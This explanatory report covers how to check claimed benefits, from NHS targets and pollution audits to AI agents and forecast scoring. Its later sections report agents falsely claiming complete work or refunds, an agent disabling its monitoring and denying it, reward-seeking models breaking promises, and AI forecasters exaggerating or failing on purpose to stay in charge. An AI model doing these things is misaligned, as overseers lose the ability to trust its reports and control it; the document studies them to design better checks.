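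*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* describes four situations in which a hospital could report the same successful figure. The whole service might have improved, or the measured part might have improved at the expense of the rest. Staff might have met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or the hospital might have missed the target and hidden the fact.

Some of the improvement was real. LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as saying that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". But the fall could have had other causes, such as the extra money the health service was receiving. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) therefore used a difference-in-differences method to compare England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but not the same regime. The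 share of patients with long waits fell more in England in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the difference depended on which data were used.

Bevan and Hood also described cases of the other three kinds. An eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years. Some ambulances waited outside emergency departments with patients on board, because the hospital's four-hour clock started only when the patient came in. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the eight-minute target.

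A patient survey gave a partial check on hospitals' reported waiting times. Hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had left within four hours, while in the survey the figure was 77 percent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but faulty memory can't easily explain a 19-point gap. Such a survey can expose false reporting, but it would miss the eye patients whose follow-ups never happened unless the questions cover follow-ups. Similarly, if a city judges a traffic AI by drivers' delay, the AI could meet its target by making pedestrians wait longer, and even a perfect audit of the drivers' delay data would not reveal this.

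### When the developer runs the trial

The results of randomised trials still seem to depend on who runs them, though such trials should leave less room for such tricks. *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared roughly 170 studies of school mathematics and reading programmes, all from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that screens education research for quality. Pupils' test scores rose by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations when a programme's developer had carried out or paid for the study, and by less than 0.2 in independent studies.

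World Bank teams and reviewers rate the same projects, but in Wolf and colleagues' comparison, developers and independent evaluators mostly studied different programmes. The developers may therefore have had better programmes to test. The researchers found evidence that this didn't fully explain the difference in results. But independent evaluators weren't assigned to programmes at random, so the two sets of studies may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

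*No effects in independent prevention trials* (Eisner, 2009) gives two explanations for why crime prevention programmes show larger effects when their developers evaluate them. In the "high-fidelity" view, the larger effects are real because developers know their programme, train the staff well and notice when someone skips a session, while an independent trial often tests a diluted version. In the "cynical" view, people with a stake in the result bias it, perhaps without realising, through many small choices about which outcomes to emphasise and how to analyse them. Eisner did not think the evidence was good enough to reject the cynical view.

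A trial could separate the two views by having the developer's staff run the programme and outsiders measure the results. A large effect would support the high-fidelity view, while an effect smaller than the one found when the developer does the measuring would favour the cynical view.

The high-fidelity explanation is plausible for AI operators because their engineers often keep adjusting the software during a trial. A saving measured under those conditions may be accurate for that site but overstate what a customer with only a manual and phone support would save.

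### Honest trials that nobody publishes

Published results can be too high on average even if every evaluator is honest, because failed trials tend to go unpublished. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, measured this using "nudges", small changes such as a reminder letter or a simpler form that are meant to get more people to do something. They obtained the records of every trial by two large American nudge units, teams that test such changes for government agencies. They compared these 126 trials, which had 23 million participants and included unpublished trials, with nudge trials in academic journals.

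Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journals, compared with 1.4 points in the units' complete records. In both groups, the people who tested a nudge had often helped to design it, so the gap doesn't simply reflect a difference between inside and outside evaluators. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by small samples, accounted for about 70 percent of the gap. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges. Unlike the units' 1.4-point average, the 70 percent estimate depends on a statistical model of which results get published.

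Small samples matter because a weak effect can reach statistical significance in a small trial only by luck. Suppose a reminder really raises enrolment by 1.4 points from a base of 20 percent, and journals publish only statistically significant gains:

| People in each group | Standard error | Trials published | Average published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 3 points | 7% | 7.2 points |
| 20,000 | 0.4 points | 94% | 1.45 points |

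The published results of the small trials overstate the benefit fivefold, although nobody altered any numbers. An independent evaluator at each trial would not have helped, but a registry would, if teams had to enter each trial before knowing its result and someone checked for missing results. Overseers of AI face a similar problem when a company installs its software at 50 sites and presents only the three with the largest savings.

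### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All the comparisons between insiders and outsiders so far leave doubt about cause, because nobody chose the evaluators at random. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) chose them at random in an experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

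From 1996, Gujarat's dirtiest factories had to submit a yearly report from a certified private auditor, who visited three times to measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The safeguards were strong on paper, since an auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose certification for a false report. But factories in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which strongly suggested that some auditors weren't taking all the readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them, and factory owners had sued, unsuccessfully, to abolish the audits on the ground that the regulator did nothing with them.

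The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the *back-checks*.
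4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne dust and soot, auditors had reported 7 percent of these factories over the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent over it. Auditors had reported 73 percent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 percent of the back-check readings fell in that range. Apparently many auditors had not measured anything and had written down a number that would pass without looking too good.

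The new system removed most of the false reports:

| Factories | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

*Share of readings for all pollutants, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.*

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories in the new one, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the whole change. Duflo and colleagues also used back-checks to compare each firm's accuracy under the two systems. The improvement within firms was somewhat smaller than the overall improvement and no longer statistically significant, perhaps because few firms had enough readings in both groups.

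The factories also polluted less under the new system. When the researchers measured both groups about six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in wastewater, and it was concentrated among the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit, but at ten times the limit it usually threatened closure or cut off the factory's power. A few very dirty factories under the old system enlarge the estimated reduction, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1 percent of readings roughly halves it. The regulator's willingness to punish was probably essential, because a factory has little reason to care about an accurate report that nobody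 acts on.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't show which parts of the new system mattered, because every factory assigned to it got the same package. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Auditors who got higher fees but no back-checks could keep the money and go on inventing readings.

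The evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and back-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution at factories in the new system fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed that season. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a recent back-check, which suggests that being caught is a deterrent. That evidence is tentative, and the researchers had not designed the randomisation to test back-checks.

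Experimental evidence therefore supports the full package, but only for one kind of audit in one state over two years. The evidence for each part comes from timing, correlation or economic reasoning. The same is true of hiring an independent team, since the gap in the education studies could partly reflect better delivery by developers. The evidence for registering every trial comes from comparing the nudge units' records with the journals. Complete records clearly give a lower average, but no one has randomly required some teams to register and not others. The federal audits show how having an official witness the measurements can fail, but not how much it helps when done properly.

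Gujarat's auditors also had an easier job than anyone checking an AI's savings, because a second team could back-check their readings by measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney. A second team checking an AI operator can reread the meter, but it can't measure what the reading would have been without the AI. The nearest equivalent to a back-check is a switchback test, which alternates between the AI and baseline control on a secret schedule and may take months rather than a single visit.

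## How accurately AI agents report their own work

AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. They sometimes report work they did not do, as many of Gujarat's auditors apparently did when they wrote up pollution readings they had never taken. This matters because an AI operator may write the status messages and monthly summaries that an overseer reads first. The best evidence comes from programming and customer service, where researchers can compare an agent's report with a complete record of what it did.

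A report can mix four statements that need different evidence. For an AI that runs a city's water pumps, they might be:

| Statement | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| I took this action | "I set pump 3 to 60 percent speed at 2 am" | The command log |
| The system is now in this state | "Pump 3 is running at 60 percent" | A sensor the agent doesn't control |
| The outcome improved | "Energy use fell by 8 percent this month" | An independent energy meter |
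| I caused the improvement | "My schedule saved 8 percent" | An estimate of energy use without the AI |

The agent may have sent its command to a pump with jammed controls. Pump 3 may have slowed down while pump 4 worked harder, so no energy was saved. Energy use may have fallen only because it rained all month and nobody watered their gardens.

### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents accurately report their own actions. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a folder to review, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service, and asks it to describe the scope of its review. The researchers then compare that description with a transcript of everything the agent opened. They define *overclaiming* as reporting work or results that the agent's own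 records contradict, so they can identify it without guessing the agent's intent. Each folder was small enough for every model to take in at once, so the agents could have reviewed all of it.

Twelve models attempted five tasks 20 times each, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. The researchers were lenient and counted a file as read if the model had seen a single distinctive line from it. They had also planted defects in the files:

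| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left files unread in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent gave a misleading account of its work, either claiming a complete review or not disclosing the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read from every file.

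The agents probably missed defects because they skipped some of the reading, not because they made false claims. They reported 83 percent of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2 percent when they hadn't. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where defects were hard to spot. But their users knew that the review was incomplete and could look again.

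The share of incomplete runs in which the model misled the user ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Models misled users in different ways. Grok-4.6 claimed a complete review in only 10 percent of its incomplete runs, but it failed to mention the gap in another 66 percent. An overseer who checks an AI operator's report only for false statements would miss omissions such as a week of bad results left out of a monthly summary.

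In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues told six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents. More reviews then covered every file, but 83 to 100 percent of the incomplete ones, depending on the model, were misleading. A deployer might have a similar problem if one agent runs the pumps and another writes the report.

### How common is it in practice?

These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files with related evidence scattered across them, because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. Five tasks are also too few to represent everything agents do.

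In ordinary use, the worst cases are much rarer. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2 percent. This figure is consistent with OverclaimBench because it counts only severe cases and includes sessions in which the agent had nothing to hide. Even that rate could be a problem for infrastructure, because an AI operator that filed a report every day would seriously misrepresent its success about seven times a year.

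Developers have started to track the problem in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic reports scores for "false completion claims" in its 2026 cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model may pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

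Newer models may be more reliable. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, an agent that doesn't cheat can still exaggerate how much of a task it has finished.

### Refunds that never happened

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether AI agents accurately report the state of a system. The study used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents change flights, handle returns or fix phone problems. After each conversation, a program checks whether the database is in the state the task required. In a *false success*, the agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

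In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the system. False successes made up 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks and 48 percent in the retail tasks, or about one in ten of all conversations. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could independently check the system, and false successes made up only 3 percent of failures.

Only one of the three kinds of task, telecoms, included a customer who could check the agent's work, and the 3 percent represents just 15 conversations. Agents also failed about half as often in the telecoms tasks, and troubleshooting a phone may give an agent fewer chances to announce a success that hasn't happened. Advani therefore treats the contrast as an observation, not as proof that checking reduced false success. Researchers could test whether it does by giving agents the same tasks and randomly assigning whether a customer can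 check the work.

Agents also misreport their work when they only have to choose between "success" and "fail". On a second benchmark, agents built on older models recorded one of the two in a database when they finished. They recorded "success" for 75.8 percent of 1,879 failed attempts. Advani had excluded from this count two agent designs that recorded "success" every time they finished, whatever the result. A green light on a control-room dashboard could be just as uninformative if the AI operator sets it.

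### Why AI judges did poorly

A deployer might use a second AI to check the first one's reports, since people can't read thousands of transcripts. Advani gave five AI judges a sample of the customer-service conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Advani measured their accuracy by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any of the instructions Advani tried.

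The judges gave too much weight to confident endings. When Advani compared failures that agents had reported as successes with failures that agents had admitted, the judges usually found the admitted failures more suspicious. A deployer who used such a judge to choose between agents could end up favouring the ones that hid their failures.

Confident wording can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests and the software's responses, the best score was still just 0.605. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help much either. Advani concludes that the judges had the information they needed and failed to use it. They included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old, so current models may do better.

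OverclaimBench also used an AI judge, but for an easier task. A program first identified the files the agent had skipped, and the judge only had to compare that list with the agent's report. An AI judge is probably more useful when it can check a report against independent facts like these than when it has to decide whether the report sounds right.

A simple program that looked for telltale words and phrases scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. If staff reviewed the tenth of conversations it rated most suspicious, they would find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent using the best AI judge. But half of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms, and its score fell below 0.7 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks. It also had to be trained on conversations with known outcomes. An overseer building a similar program for savings claims would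 need many claims already shown to be true or false, and testing each one might take months.

### Error, carelessness or deception?

False reports can come from error, carelessness or deception. An agent makes an *honest error* if it accurately reports misleading evidence, such as a reading from a stuck sensor. *Careless reporting* means making a claim without checking it, even though the agent's own records may contradict it. In *strategic deception*, the agent has worked out that a claim is false and makes it anyway to gain something, such as a better rating. Better sensors reduce errors, and comparing reports with logs can catch carelessness. Deception is harder to detect because the agent may tailor its reports to the checks it expects.

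OverclaimBench can't separate carelessness from deception because it disregards intent by design. Even an agent's developer may not know why it gave a false report. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent had removed a monitoring tool and falsely told the user it had not, and the company had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

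Researchers can learn more about a false report by changing what the agent expects to gain. A false report caused by a stuck sensor should stay the same whatever the agent expects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study how training affects honesty. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

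Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a *grader*, often a program, scores the model's attempts and training reinforces high-scoring behaviour. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it expects the grader to reward, which Højmark and colleagues call *reward-seeking*. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

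To tell them apart, the researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed those preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

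| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any of these documents. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promise most of the time, but that helps only if the model still expects someone to grade its honesty once it is in use. The results were similar in a test where the model was threatened with bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. That situation is worryingly close to that of an AI operator whose figures go to a regulator.

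The experiment covers one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and versions of o3 without safety training, so its percentages don't apply to the model OpenAI released. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

### When a false claim scores better

Reward-seeking could explain why agents overclaim if graders rely on their final reports. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a grader gives 1 point for a report of finished work, 0.6 for an honest report of partial work and 0 for a false claim that the grader detects. If the grader detects false claims with probability p, an agent with unfinished work can expect 1 − p points for claiming to have finished, which is more than 0.6 whenever p is below 40 percent. The chance of detecting a false claim such as "I prevented a blackout" may be close to zero.

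Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models tested in OverclaimBench came out after this change, but they still misled users in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped with impossible tasks without carrying over to long, tedious ones.

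Smyth and colleagues also suggest that a model could learn to overclaim without trying to please anyone. If its training tasks were so easy that it always finished them, reporting that it had finished would always have been accurate, and it could have learned to end every report that way without learning to check. OverclaimBench didn't test either explanation, so the link between reward-seeking and overclaiming is plausible but unproven.

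### Users can misjudge the benefit too

A deployer's own staff may misjudge whether an AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

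These developers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had done the work themselves. Control-room staff may have even less information to judge from if the AI makes thousands of small adjustments that nobody notices.

The slowdown measured in the first trial is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

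METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

Users' own estimates of how much AI helps them have meanwhile grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, depending on the question's wording. Some of the difference may come from quick, low-value tasks that people would not have done without AI, such as building a dashboard that adds little to a project. A utility could similarly count thousands of AI adjustments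 as a benefit even if few of them saved much.

METR warns against taking these answers at face value. It examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Only two had public work it could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Most respondents may well be more productive with AI, but we can't tell from their answers how much more.

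### From finished work to caused benefits

OverclaimBench and Advani's study tested reports of completed work, not causal claims about infrastructure. METR's trial did test causal claims, but ones made by people. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that 80 percent of AI operators' savings claims are misleading, or that only 2 percent are.

Causal claims are also harder to check against an agent's records. The water-pump AI's log and the meter readings wouldn't contradict "my schedule saved 8 percent", even if rain caused the whole drop. An agent might be more cautious about such claims because they are obviously uncertain, or less cautious because its records can't disprove them.

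Researchers could test how accurately an agent reports its savings by using a simulated water network, where they can run the same month with and without the agent to find the true saving. The agent would control the pumps, see only the data a real operator would have, and write a monthly report. In some months its schedule would save nothing while rain reduced energy use by 8 percent. A good report would adjust for the rain or say that the cause was unclear. The researchers could count how often the agent attributed the full 8 percent to its schedule, then repeat the test after telling it that its deployer would keep whichever AI reported the largest savings.

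## Scoring forecasts so that honest counterfactuals pay

A deployer that keeps whichever AI reports the largest savings rewards exaggeration. An overseer could instead reward accurate forecasts. Each week, the AI operator of a cooling plant would predict the plant's energy use under its own control and under the fallback controller. If it predicts 90 and 100 MWh, it is claiming a saving of 10 MWh. Only one of the two controllers then runs the plant, so the overseer can check only that controller's forecast against the meter. Whether the AI has a reason to be honest in the other forecast depends on how the overseer chooses the controller.

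### What makes a scoring rule proper

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) calls a rule *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. Paying a forecaster $5 whatever happens is proper, but it gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate.

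Squared error is strictly proper. Take a forecast of the probability that the plant stays within its weekly energy budget, and count success as 1 and failure as 0. The loss is (forecast − outcome)², so lower is better. A forecaster that believes the probability is q and reports p expects a loss of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p equals q. The second comes from uncertainty, and even an honest forecaster can't avoid it. It is largest when q is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain.

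### Why picking the better forecast fails

Suppose controller A would succeed with probability 0.6 and controller B with probability 0.1, and the AI knows this. The overseer always uses the controller with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast. If the AI is honest, the overseer uses A, and the AI's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the AI gives A only a 0.05 chance, the overseer uses B, and the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The AI scores better by understating A's chance of success, because B's likely failure is easier to predict.

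If A is the fallback, the lie also keeps the AI in charge. The lie wouldn't show up in the record, because B would succeed in about one week in ten, as forecast, and nobody would see A run.

Forecasters can have another reason to steer a decision if they earn credit for correcting each other. In a *decision market*, they take turns revising a public set of forecasts, one for each option. The organiser pays each forecaster for improving the forecast for the option it finally chooses. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths, but the last expert to forecast knows that solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims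 that wind can't make a profit, the company invests in solar and the expert is paid for the correction.

### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues' solution is to choose the option at random and divide the score by the probability of the option chosen. The probabilities can favour the option with the better forecast, but none may be zero. Let P(a) be the probability of choosing option a, and S(a) the score that the forecast for a would earn on average. Then

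expected score = sum over all options of P(a) × [S(a) ÷ P(a)]
= sum over all options of S(a)

The probabilities cancel, so the AI gains nothing by changing them and does best by making every forecast honest. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one exam question per student. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for more, students have reason to prepare for every question.

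In the plant example, suppose the overseer uses the controller with the better forecast 90 percent of the time:

| Forecast for A | Better forecast always wins | Better forecast wins 90% of the time, loss divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 (false) | 0.09 | 0.63 |

*Expected loss. The forecast for B is an honest 0.1 in both rows.*

Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision market can't be strictly proper unless every option has a chance of being chosen. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that will never be used, any given report has the same expected score for both. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both. There are exceptions with a single forecaster, but the researchers doubt that they are useful in practice. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), forecasters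 don't need to know the exact probabilities; they only have to trust that every option has a chance.

This method has two drawbacks. The overseer must sometimes use the controller it thinks is worse, and rarely used controllers can produce very large scores. If B has a 1 percent chance of running and the AI gives it a 0.1 probability of success, an unexpected success produces a loss of 0.81 ÷ 0.01, or 81. That is more than the AI would expect to lose in 300 ordinary weeks with A. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows that if the overseer pays for forecasts, its largest possible payment grows without limit as the smallest probability of running any controller approaches zero.

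A randomised switchback avoids the second drawback. Because a fair coin chooses the controller, the AI's forecasts can't influence the choice, and plain squared error works without division. The AI must submit both forecasts before it learns the result of the toss. Otherwise it could forecast anything for the controller that won't run without affecting its score. A switchback can measure the average saving without forecasts, but an AI whose forecasts have proved accurate can also estimate the saving in a particular week, such as the hottest of the year.

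### Doing without random choice

Many overseers will dislike choosing at random. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* itself calls it "simply not credible" that a manager would risk hiring a slower developer to keep forecasters honest. One alternative is to pay a single expert a share of the profit and ask it to recommend an option. The overseer can then always follow the advice, but doesn't learn how much worse the other option would have been, which is what a benefit claim is about.

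An overseer could also compare the AI's decisions with a rival's recommendations. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, models this as a government, whose decisions have visible results, and an opposition, whose proposals are never tried. Each cares only about being judged the better informed. A suitable scoring test can identify the better-informed side in the long run if both choose at the same time, but no scoring test can do so in general if one reacts to the other's choice. Even the successful test encourages bad decisions. With two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed side can also secure more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and a coin toss would secure half.

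In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) makes two or more forecasters compete by subtracting the others' average score from each one's own. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the overseer towards a more predictable option, because doing so helps its rivals just as much. The overseer can therefore safely choose the option with the best forecast every time. However, only the forecast for that option is sure to be honest, and a benefit claim also needs an honest forecast for the alternative. To get honest forecasts for other options, Hudson has the overseer choose at random among those it would be willing to use, which at least excludes dangerous ones. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

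*Proxy forecasting* can test forecasts for both options without choosing between them at random. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a method in which the decision-maker has a private clue about an option, and forecasters predict the clue instead of the outcome. In the paper's simulations, a good option gives a positive clue two times in three, and a bad one does so one time in three. A forecaster who is 90 percent sure that an option is good should therefore forecast a positive clue with probability 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or 63 percent. A decision-maker who knows these rates can recover the 90 percent from the forecast. Forecasts are scored only against the clue, so forecasters can't improve their scores by steering the decision.

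For a cooling plant, the clue could be a verifier's private simulation of the week under the fallback. But the AI would then be scored on how well it predicts the simulation, including its mistakes. If the simulator makes the fallback look 5 percent worse than it is, the AI scores best by repeating the error, much as some World Bank teams adjusted their ratings to suit the reviewers. Wang and Pfeiffer also assume that the clue is independent of the forecasters' own information and that nobody colludes. An AI that supplies the simulator's data could violate both assumptions.

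### When the forecaster wants to stay in charge

All these methods assume that the forecaster cares only about its score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who will move a ceremony into a banquet hall if rain is likely, and a weather forecaster related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If the mayor knows each possible gain only to within a range of $2,000, the forecaster can gain at most twice that, $4,000, by misreporting.

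The mayor's decision doesn't affect the rain, so the mayor can always score the forecast. An overseer choosing between controllers would need both Boutilier's deduction and a way to score the untried option. The deduction suits a company that sells an AI operator, because a contract specifies part of the company's stake. If the seller earns $10,000 for each month that its AI runs the plant, the overseer could pay the same fee for months when the fallback runs it, so that only accuracy changes the seller's monthly income.

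Nobody knows what staying in charge is worth to an AI, if anything, so there is no obvious amount to deduct. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a small stake can distort forecasts. Suppose the overseer lets the AI run the plant only if it forecasts at least a 0.7 chance of success, and the AI believes the chance is 0.6. Reporting 0.7 adds only 0.01 to its expected squared error, so the AI gains by exaggerating if it values a week in charge at more than 0.01 points. If the chance of approval instead rises by the same amount as the forecast, a stake of 0.2 points is enough to make the AI report 0.7 instead of 0.6.

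Exaggeration of this size is hard to detect because the number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration. Detecting an exaggeration of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 forecasts, or about two years of weekly ones, and detecting 0.05 takes four times as many. Lovén and colleagues confirmed their predictions in experiments on three families of open-weight models. The experiments rewarded autonomy, so they don't show that AI operators seek it without such a reward.

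Chen and colleagues' random choice doesn't solve this problem if a better forecast still raises the AI's chance of running the plant. Using fixed odds, whatever the AI forecasts, would solve it for the length of the trial. The overseer could then base the permanent decision on the energy measured in the trial, not the forecasts, so the AI would gain nothing by exaggerating them. Lovén and colleagues also suggest separating roles, which here could mean having one AI forecast and another run the plant.

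### When the forecaster runs the plant

Most of this research also assumes that a forecaster can affect the result only through its forecast. But an AI operator controls the equipment, so an accuracy score alone can reward it for failing on purpose. If the AI does its best and succeeds with probability 0.6, its expected loss is 0.24. If it wastes energy until failure is certain and then forecasts failure, its loss is zero.

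In this example, the overseer can remove the incentive by also awarding 1 point for every success, whichever controller is running. An honest AI's expected score is then q − q(1 − q) = q², which always rises with the chance of success. The fallback's successes need to earn the point too, because otherwise the AI could leave it a warm tank and correctly forecast that it would fail. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) similarly adds a scaled accuracy score to a reward based on the decision-maker's own benefit. Audits, such as checking the tank's temperature at each handover, can also help. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs scoring rules that discourage manipulation in a model that includes audits.

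Forecasts can also change outcomes by influencing the people who read them. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term *performative prediction* for cases where making a prediction can change reality. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, for readers who use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate once published. Under squared error, the 10 and 90 percent forecasts both have an expected loss of 0.09, so the AI has no incentive to choose the one that makes a run unlikely over the one that makes it likely.

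When a forecast can influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate. In simple simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5 to 10 percent. For yes-or-no questions, they designed scoring rules that make the error as small as the overseer likes, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome is limited. They proved that no such rules exist for questions with more than two outcomes.

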